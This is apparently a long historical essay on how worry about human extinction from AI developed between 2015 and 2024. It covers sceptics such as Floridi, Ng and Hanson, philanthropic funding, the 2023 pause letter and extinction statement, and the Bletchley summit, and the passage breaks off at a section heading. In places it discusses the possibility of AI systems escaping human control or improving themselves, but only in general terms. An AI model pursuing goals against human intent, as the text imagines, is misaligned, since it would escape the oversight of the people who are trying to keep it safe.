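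Even the inventors of the cycle did not seem confident that it would run its course. Daniel Castro titled an article *The U.S. May Lose the AI Race Because of An Unchecked Techno-Panic* (Castro), although in his own model familiarity checks a panic. In January 2018, half a year after Hagemann had declared the peak, ITIF was still urging policymakers, in testimony to a California state commission, not to give in to the "rising techno-panic". In May 2023, ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023) again placed the public near a peak. ITIF could fairly answer that generative AI, which produces text and images, was a new technology with its own cycle, but in that case the worry about AI as a whole may never reach the last stage.

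### Comparisons with religion

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford like Bostrom, was among the most scornful critics. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (spring 2015), he divided the debate into two churches. His "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people alive today must prevent this or make the outcome benign. His "AItheists", among them the philosopher John Searle, believe that no computer could ever really think. Floridi thought both churches were wrong. He considered true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin building it.

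Floridi answered three arguments. The first is that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. He agreed, but said the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The second is that a superintelligence could appear. He replied that this is only a logical possibility, as when someone says he could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human. He contrasted it with the real warning in "I could be sick tomorrow" when the speaker already feels unwell. The third argument extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing power. Floridi pointed out that many growth curves flatten into an S, and borrowed a joke from The Economist, which had extrapolated the weight of farmed turkeys until they were as big as people.

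The reply about growth curves shows that growth need not go on forever, but not that it will stop below human level, which is what matters for the argument about superintelligence. The reply about bare possibility depends on whether AI in 2015 was more like the example of feeling slightly unwell or the example of the butterfly. Floridi offered evidence on this in a Financial Times article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016). At the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, a judge told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program, which won that year's consolation prize, answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Better answers might not have changed Floridi's mind, since he held that smart technologies are no more a step towards real AI than climbing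 a tree is a step towards the moon.

Floridi was less confident about the future of the worry than about its merits. He suspected that the two churches would "continue their diatribes" for the time being, and he advised everyone else to ignore them. He had once found the worry merely funny but changed his mind, partly because Gates, Hawking and Musk had made it a real concern, and partly because he thought it distracted people from poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Aeon, he quoted Good's passage and called the worry "an old fear" that dates to the 1960s. He was still arguing against it after 2019, in *Ultraintelligent Machines*. In 2015 Floridi, like Hanson, bet on the technology, offering to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner gold medal before 16 July 2018. He offered no bet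 on how many people would be worried by then.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, compared the worry with religion at greater length in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He was fair enough to set out his opponents' case first, in six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. They arise from ordinary physics.
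3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and nothing suggests that humans are near the upper limit.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at electronic speed.
6. Whatever its goals were, such a machine would want to improve itself.

Most of Cegłowski's objections concern the last premise and the assumption that intelligence brings power. He said that Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, despite being much cleverer than the cat. He argued that intelligence need not bring ambition, since his most brilliant roommate did little but play video games. Intel's best chip designers, he said, would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island, because their ability depends on a whole civilisation. He also argued that the successful AI of 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and that these networks had no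 obvious part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself cleverer.

These objections vary in strength. The roommate example shows that a clever agent may lack drive, but the danger Bostrom described requires only that some capable systems pursue a goal hard. The cat is an odd example, because people generally do decide where cats live. The desert island argument is better and resembles Hanson's point that no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world, although a machine connected to the internet would not be isolated in that way.

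Cegłowski also argued from the outside, judging the belief by the people who hold it. In his example, strangers in robes come to the door and argue, irrefutably, that a UFO is coming. A listener who cannot answer them may still be right to send them away. He thought the movement around AI risk resembled a religion, with a godlike being, a promise of immortality, great urgency and a need for money. Like Hagemann, he was arguing from a reference class, but he used religions rather than gadgets, and religions can last for thousands of years. Because such ideas appeal to religious instincts, he said, "once they take hold they are hard to uproot". He predicted a backlash against manipulative behaviour by the technology elite, but he did not say that the belief would die out.

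Other critics gave the worry a long history. In the magazine Skeptic, Shermer treated the fear of runaway AI as a variation on "one of the oldest myths in history", in which people play God with their technologies and lose control of them. Geist (2015), in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, presented Bostrom's book as the culmination of decades-long intellectual trends. The philosopher Don Howard answered Musk's 2017 speech more directly. In *Apocalyptomania*, he wrote "Elon Musk is wrong" and complained that people who gave such warnings rarely spelled out the argument in detail.

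### Critics who thought the worry premature

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison in a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* (Ng), adding that people had not even landed on the planet yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported a version about killer robots, along with Ng's warning that robots would take people's jobs. By 2017 he was also saying that the hype about evil AI covered up the more serious problem of lost jobs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

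Ng did not rule out the danger. In the 2015 interview he allowed that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in some hundreds of years, after people had settled there, and that they would then have to deal with it. His comparison assumes that people will see the problem long in advance. A colony of 1,000 people that doubled every 35 years, for instance, would need about 700 years to reach a billion, and people could track its growth by census. Bostrom worried that AI might improve too fast for anyone to react. The two men disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be, and Ng's confidence that the problem could wait depends on his assumption that AI will advance slowly and visibly.

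The comparison also implies that concern should grow as machines approach human ability, as it would on Mars once people had landed there. LeCun seems to have held a similar view. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum discussion ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), a commenter summarised a video of LeCun. According to the commenter, LeCun thought human-level AI was not near, agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues once it was, and wanted people to discuss those issues but not act on them yet.

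In 2016 Oren Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He had asked AI researchers only when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent of those who answered chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded from this that few experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell attacked this inference in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked about this in his survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell himself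 had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni counted him among the people who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That figure includes the 7.5 per cent who expected it within 25 years, and leaves only 25 per cent who did not expect it at all.

The critics of the survey were right that an expected date doesn't measure danger. People can think something is both distant and dangerous, as many do about climate change. The critics' historical example was less convincing because it was hand-picked, like ITIF's examples of the camera and the transistor. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

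In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote only that "time will tell" about their remaining differences. In his survey, he had asked whether researchers expected superintelligence soon, and the results gave no reason to think that people would stop worrying about it.

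### How many of them forecast a fad

The table sorts the main statements by the claim that each one makes.

| Critic | Date | Words used | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi | 2015 | "ludicrously implausible" | Mistaken; expects the dispute to continue for now |
| Ng, in Jezebel | 2015 | "overpopulation on the planet Mars" | Premature |
| ITIF | January 2016 | "feverish hand-wringing" | Mistaken; fears lasting harm to AI research |
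| Etzioni, quoted by Dafoe and Russell | 2016 | "beyond the foreseeable horizon" | Premature |
| Cegłowski, in Idle Words | October 2016 | "hard to uproot" | Mistaken; expects the belief to persist |
| Thierer and colleagues | 2017 | "not guaranteed" | Uncertain, so too early to regulate |
| Hagemann | April 2017 | "will inevitably pass" | Attention will fall (fear of AI in general) |
| Hagemann | July 2017 | "deflating dread" | Attention will fall (extinction included) |
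| Pethokoukis, in The Week | 2017 | "the worst yet to come" | Attention will rise first |
| Howard | 2017 | "Elon Musk is wrong" | Mistaken |

Only Hagemann in this group clearly predicted that the alarm would fade. He did so twice, and only his July forecast is plainly about extinction. Thierer came closest among the others, because he put AI on a curve that ends in "moving on", and Pethokoukis repeated that curve. None of them predicted that the alarm would leave no lasting institutions. ITIF and the Mercatus writers campaigned as if they feared it would leave some.

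In print, only a minority of the critics predicted that worry about extinction from AI would be a passing fad. The others dismissed the worry without predicting that it would pass. The forecast may have been more common in conversation and on social media. The critics who wrote about panic cycles were mostly American policy analysts arguing against regulation. The AI researchers among the critics, Ng, LeCun and Etzioni, made claims about how soon machines would become dangerous.

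## The years of low public attention, 2017 to 2022

For most of the five years after Hagemann forecast "deflating dread" in July 2017, public discussion of AI fit the forecast. Extinction was a minor theme, and politicians who took up AI dealt mainly with other problems. Meanwhile, the organisations that had grown out of concern about extinction hired more people and found richer donors.

### The worries that took over

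On 11 March 2018 Musk told an audience in Austin, Texas, that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Hawking died three days later. By 19 March the press was covering two other technology stories with identifiable victims. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, and a self-driving Uber test car had killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

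Evidence of bias in AI systems appeared around the same time. In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men. San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with strict duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. The proposal had no rules for superintelligence, or even for general-purpose AI models.

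Thierer had suggested that new fears may displace old ones, which fits the period better than the explanation that consumers calm down as they get used to a product. Reporters and legislators had measurable problems that were already hurting people. The change also counts against Hagemann's other forecast, from April 2017, that fear of AI in general would pass. By 2021 some of the worries he had in mind, such as loss of privacy, had led to laws or proposed laws.

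Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still drew public criticism five years after it was published. On 14 May 2019, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks argued in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, that the book was close to science fiction. He thought its formula for the growth of intelligence looked like Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance, and called it "decorative rather than quantitative". He also asked why a machine able to override its programming would keep the same goals forever, a question that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis was meant to answer. Wilks warned his listeners about "one more scary-AI article", so such articles were evidently still appearing.

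Other books followed Bostrom's. Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that there was about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. In December 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, on living with AI.

### Principles, laboratories and grants

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and others to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss a list of proposed principles. The institute kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Unlike the institute's 2015 open letter, the Asilomar principles mention "catastrophic or existential risks". They call for planning in proportion to the expected impact of these risks, and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. Well over 1,000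 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution. Neither the principles nor the resolution bound any company, but researchers had become more willing to sign a statement about existential risk at a time when newspapers were losing interest in the subject.

Two of the leading laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, had safety teams by 2017. Musk and others had founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. In June 2017 the two teams published a joint experiment on the problem of badly specified goals. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that was closer to what they wanted. One program learned to predict their choices, and another learned to move the robot in ways the first program would rate highly. After about 900 choices the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a definition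 of one. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots more helpful, so it became hard to tell how much of the growth in safety research came from fear of losing control of AI and how much from the need for a better product.

Most of the philanthropic money came from Open Philanthropy, the smaller of the two main donors in 2015. These are some of its larger grants:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period |
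|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | 3 years |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | up to £13.4 million | 3 years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million | 5 years |
| 2020 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $7.7 million | 2 years |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $11.4 million | 5 years |

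The grant to OpenAI alone was more than four times the total of the 2015 competition. The largest grant went to a centre that works mainly on national security, including competition with China, so only part of that grant counts as funding for work on existential risk. Russell had founded the Berkeley centre in 2016 to study how to keep AI systems under human control.

The Future of Life Institute also kept funding projects after its first contracts ran out. It gave about $2 million to ten projects in 2018, and in 2021 it announced a $25 million programme paid for by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That year, several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which presented itself as a safety-focused AI laboratory. It raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference.

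Bayesian Investor's blog post *Another AI Winter?* (December 2019) considered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "somewhat at risk for reduced funding". It also suggested that intellectual fads might influence the Future of Humanity Institute's donors enough to cause trouble in several years. These forecasts about institutions were more specific than any made by the critics of 2015 to 2017. Within months the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received its largest grant so far. The Future of Humanity Institute did run into trouble, but with its university rather than its donors. From 2020 the philosophy faculty at Oxford stopped it from hiring and raising money.

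Work on AI risk lost a large donor in 2022. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $132 million to projects on AI and other risks by the middle of that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some grant recipients lost money they had counted on, but the field survived because Open Philanthropy continued to fund it. The field was still small, with about 400 people worldwide working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, according to a 2022 estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

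### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson thought that even this was too much too soon. In an interview with AI Impacts on 5 September 2019, he agreed that AI would one day deserve a great deal of effort, but argued that people who waited would know more about the systems they had to control and would have more resources left to spend on them. He thought anyone who wanted to start early therefore needed to show that AI was an exception to this.

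The main argument for an exception was the possibility of a sudden intelligence explosion, which Hanson had debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more than a decade earlier. If such an explosion could happen at any time and nobody could influence it once it began, all useful work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson thought this scenario was possible but that people overestimated its probability. He added that many of them had since moved away from it without giving him another reason to hurry.

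Much of Hanson's case depended on what he called lumpiness, meaning how much progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. Suppose that human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 0.5 per cent next year and about 5 per cent over the next ten years. Hanson agreed that this would be a reason to do something now. If progress consists of many small steps, the total time might vary by only 10 per cent or so, so human-level AI would arrive after 180 to 220 years and the chance within ten years would be practically zero.

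Hanson believed the evidence favoured progress in small steps. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a real jump, but in his view no larger than others in 70 years of computing. From outside, the current AI boom still looked to him like the earlier ones. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In surveys, researchers usually estimated 40 or 50 years, but Hanson distrusted this because they gave roughly twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

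The interviewers suggested that building up a field of trained researchers might still be useful. Hanson asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of dealing with nuclear war, addiction to social media or police invasions of privacy. He said those people could have done nothing useful, and that "building up a field way in advance is crazy". He would have kept between a dozen and 100 people thinking about AI risk, partly so that somebody could tell when it was time to do more. He might also have set up a system for tracking progress.

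Unlike many of the op-eds of 2015, this argument compares the time needed for the work with the time available. But it depends on his estimate of a century or more, which most of the researchers in the surveys he mentioned disagreed with.

Hanson also feared that early warnings would do harm. He said that enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that the time for space colonisation had come, and people had learned to ignore them. The public might therefore wait too long when the time did come. He expected the same "crying wolf effect" with AI. People would later see the concern as overblown and attribute it to computer people's habit of exaggerating. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus voiced the same worry in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a later attack on people who claim that human-level AI is near.

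This is the closest Hanson came to the fad forecast, but his forecast is about belief. He expected people to discount future warnings because they remembered earlier ones. The quiet years provided no test of this, since there was no new wave of warnings for the public to dismiss. The effect also requires earlier warnings to have proved false, and most of those from 2014 and 2015 had not set a date that could pass by 2021. Gates had spoken of a few decades, and the researchers in Bostrom's survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

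The caution Hanson recommended may keep experts credible without getting anyone to act. He wanted 100 cautious experts without the "100,000 fans", and he gave computer security as an example of a field where experts give careful warnings without a public outcry. But he admitted that most firms ignore those experts because the firms have more urgent business concerns.

He was one of the best-informed sceptics, and in 2019 he also complained that AI risk took up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. He wanted a book in which it filled one chapter out of twenty.

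### The forecast about DeepMind's staff

That November, Hanson spoke at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on new technologies. The forecasting website Metaculus has a page, *Foresight 2020*, that lists twelve statements from the meeting about the coming year. One is that DeepMind's staff would shrink by more than 20 per cent by 2 November 2020. A cut of that size at a leading laboratory would have been an early sign of an AI winter.

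Bayesian Investor first reported that Hanson had predicted a cut in DeepMind's staff, then added a correction. Hanson had explained in the comments that the organisers asked each speaker for a topic the audience could forecast. He chose DeepMind's staff because the answer would be known within a year and would bear on the other subjects of his talk. He had not said that a cut was likely. The confusion is understandable, because the Metaculus page says that participants "were asked to offer predictions".

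Metaculus asked its users in *By November 2nd, 2020, will 80% or fewer people be employed by DeepMind* whether the company would shrink from 836 employees to 668 or fewer. The 174 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 1 per cent, and the question resolved as "No". The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020) reported that DeepMind had around 1,000 employees by then, roughly a fifth more than the starting figure, and that its staff costs had risen from £398 million in 2018 to £468 million in 2019. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, the company made a profit of £43.8 million in 2020.

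The expected bust had not reached DeepMind by the end of 2020, so people who thought fear of AI would fade because the technology would disappoint could not cite DeepMind as evidence. This doesn't count as a failed forecast by Hanson, because he gave no probability.

### A paragraph in the British strategy

The first serious sign of government interest was an easily missed statement in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021). It says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can, and it is non-aligned if its goals conflict with what people want. The strategy's next paragraph turns to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure.

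Two of the ten actions in the chapter on governance concern the long term. The Office for AI, a small government unit, was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. The government was also to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on ways to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither action came with a budget, a deadline or a new body. Most of the chapter is about regulators, technical standards, bias and data protection. Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* listed the risks as algorithmic bias, discrimination and misuse of personal and financial data.

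Someone had persuaded the government of a large country to include the worry in an official plan, though only in one paragraph, and to assign it to an office. This would have been surprising in early 2014.

### Judging the forecast at the end of 2021

By the end of 2021, one could fairly say that the public scare of 2014 and 2015 had passed. Musk's warnings no longer framed the debate, and the main laws and proposals dealt with harms that already existed. Hagemann had correctly expected this when Pethokoukis and ITIF thought the panic was still growing. It was less accurate to say that attention had returned to its level before the scare, given the Reith Lectures, the British strategy and the number of researchers who now discussed existential risk openly. Hanson wrote in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022) that the conversation had become "much larger" since its early days, and complained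 that it no longer included him.

The part of the forecast about institutions already looked doubtful. Organisations active in 2015 had survived the loss of publicity, and new ones with much more money had joined them. A sceptic could still object that no government had created a body to address the risk and that a single donor, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work. If it had changed its priorities in 2021, several of these organisations might have closed.

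Progress in AI was also a reason not to treat the lull as permanent. Many critics had called the worry premature because machines were so far from human ability, and that gap was narrowing. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write passable essays on almost any subject, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Anyone who had accepted the critics' argument in 2015 should have been less sure of it by the end of 2021.

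## The extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about two months later it had 100 million users. A more capable model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. People who had known superintelligence only from films and newspaper columns could now use a program that wrote essays, corrected computer code and passed law exams. Within weeks the press was again covering the risk of extinction from AI, and this time heads of government took up the subject too.

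### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a much blunter one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. They also asked for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

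The new letter's signatories, unlike those of 2015, asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and the letter's notes cite both Bostrom's book and a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models. Several of these researchers promptly objected that the letter drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. More than 30,000 people, including Musk, Russell and Bengio, had signed by the first anniversary, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). As in 2015, the total is a poor measure of how many feared extinction, because people could sign out of concern about jobs or propaganda.

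No laboratory paused, and Musk was himself setting up a new AI company, xAI, that spring.

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning. Startup Daily noted that he had not signed the pause letter. In a post quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. His more immediate worries were job losses and fake images and text. He also feared that machines would become cleverer than people. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted him as saying he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. He had previously agreed with Ng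 and Etzioni about timing, and he became more worried when he shortened his estimate.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date, probability, cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about the pause, about how a catastrophe might happen, or about whether one was likely at all could still sign it.

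The organisers wanted to change what people felt able to discuss. Researchers who worry privately may all keep quiet because each thinks the others would laugh, and a public list of names shows them how many others share the worry. The fear of ridicule had some basis. In Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, an academic who helped to promote the statement said that people used to mock him for his concerns. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that the signatories meant future systems and that nobody was blaming ChatGPT or GPT-4 for the danger.

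The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The standard AI textbook's two authors also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* also noted the absence of Gary Marcus and Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun.

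Many of the signatories had been part of the earlier alarm. Gates, who signed, had said in 2015 that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. A later copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has a longer list of signatories, including Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark and Buterin. It also includes Brundage and Dafoe, who had defended Bostrom's argument against its critics in 2015 and 2016 and by then worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their signatures show that a small group had stayed worried and moved into influential jobs, but the signatures of people who had earlier played down the danger are more informative.

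Bengio is the clearest case. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked him about machines that improve themselves and become hard to control. Bengio replied that this was "not how AI is built these days", and that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment, although he agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences. He also said he would accept that a machine understood language if it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, which he thought was still far off. By the spring of 2023 anyone could try this with GPT-4, and it usually did well. Bengio then signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. His change of mind is evidence that AI had advanced faster than he expected, but it doesn't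 settle whether he was right about the danger in 2016 or in 2023.

Eric Horvitz's signature is easier to reconcile with what he had said before, because he had expected safety to come from precautions and the statement appealed for more of them. In 2015 the Microsoft researcher did not believe that people would lose control of AI. His reason, given in the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, was that "we will be very proactive" about how to use it.

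Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the statement in 2023, although he had complained at a London conference in 2015 that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", as eTeknix reported in *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* (2015). His signature was on the list by 13 August, when someone mentioned it in a reply to Leong's forum question *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* (2023). A month later he called the subject a "completely bonkers distraction" from privacy, bias and online moderation, in an interview quoted by Confino in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’* (2023). He also said in the interview that he wanted limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and suggested licensing such work like the handling of anthrax. Self-improvement is the mechanism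 of Good's intelligence explosion, so Suleyman took the mechanism seriously while dismissing talk about where it might lead. The statement was only one short sentence, so we can't tell from a signature how much time the signatory thought the subject deserved.

The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the suspicion that the statement was a marketing ploy. A company may benefit if customers think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a large company can afford rules that would ruin a small one. These motives could explain some of the executives' signatures, but not those of professors with nothing to sell, or of Hinton, who had just given up a senior job at Google. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The suspicion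 still matters for the fad forecast, because executives who talked about extinction to help their business could be expected to stop when it began to hurt their business.

### The panic cycle applied to generative AI

A few weeks before the extinction statement, Grady and Castro, two analysts at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, repeated the fad forecast for generative AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, they placed the technology in the "rising panic" stage of the panic cycle that Castro had helped to devise in 2015, and said it was still heading towards the "height of hysteria".

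According to the model, the fears would next deflate as people got used to the new tools, apart from an occasional "micropanic" after a scandal. In the last stage, the people Grady and Castro called alarmists would move on to a newer technology. Grady and Castro therefore argued that lawmakers should "hit pause" on any rules aimed at generative AI until then, and that any laws that were needed should address actual harms.

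The forecast covers fear of generative AI as a whole, including worries about art, essays, jobs, disinformation and extinction. Grady and Castro gave extinction little separate treatment. They wrote that events would not prove the comparison between AI and nuclear war valid, "at least not anytime soon". With that qualification, they were calling the fear premature rather than the danger imaginary.

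They gave no dates either, but their historical cases suggest a timescale. Coleridge was complaining about the multitude of books in 1817, and the fear of novels subsided only in the early twentieth century. The New York Times attacked Edison's recording devices in 1878, and American musicians were still refusing to make records in 1942. The panic over films was shorter. A Danish minister told the police to watch the cinemas in 1907, and opinion turned in the 1930s. If fear of generative AI began in 2022 and lasted as long as the fear of films, lawmakers who took the advice would wait until about 2050.

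The film case also shows that a passing fear can leave an institution behind. The British film industry set up a board of censors in 1913, and by 1926 its rules had grown from two to seven. People stopped worrying that cinema would ruin the young, but the board still classifies films today, under a slightly different name. When home videos caused a new panic in the 1980s, Parliament turned to the same board and banned the supply of videos it had not approved.

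James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a similar forecast from different cases. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, after predictions of famine, overpopulation and the exhaustion of oil. He wrote that none of these catastrophes had occurred and that people had "discreetly forgotten" most of them. He also counted a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a false alarm, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But that figure includes only the deaths that governments recorded. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggested. He accepted that nuclear war had been a real existential threat, but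 thought that no other technology posed one.

### The Bletchley summit

Politicians soon began quoting the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, in which he also mentioned superintelligence and told people not to lose sleep over the risk. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

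The Bletchley summit was about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. About 150 people came, including the American vice-president Kamala Harris, von der Leyen, the United Nations secretary-general and a Chinese vice-minister. Musk, Bengio, Russell and LeCun also attended, as did executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. One discussion on the first day was about losing control of frontier AI.

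On that day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. It also recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*), and lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern.

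The declaration does not mention extinction. The closest it comes is a phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on a forum where many people worry about existential risk, noted that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover and graded the wording "maybe B+". The phrase expresses much the same idea as the open letter of 2015, and it was mild enough for both the United States and China to accept. In eight years, this mild version of the worry had moved from a volunteer group's website to a text agreed by governments.

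*The Bletchley Declaration* did not require anyone to act. In it, the governments "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, and "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It includes no deadlines, inspections or penalties. The most definite commitment was to meet again, at a virtual summit co-hosted by South Korea and then in person in France, as Chambers (2023) reported. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, made a voluntary agreement with leading companies that governments should have a part in testing new models before release.

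The summit also led to a scientific review of the risks, with Bengio in charge. The interim version, by 75 experts, came out in May 2024 and described losing control of AI as a possibility that experts disagreed about.

### The first safety institutes

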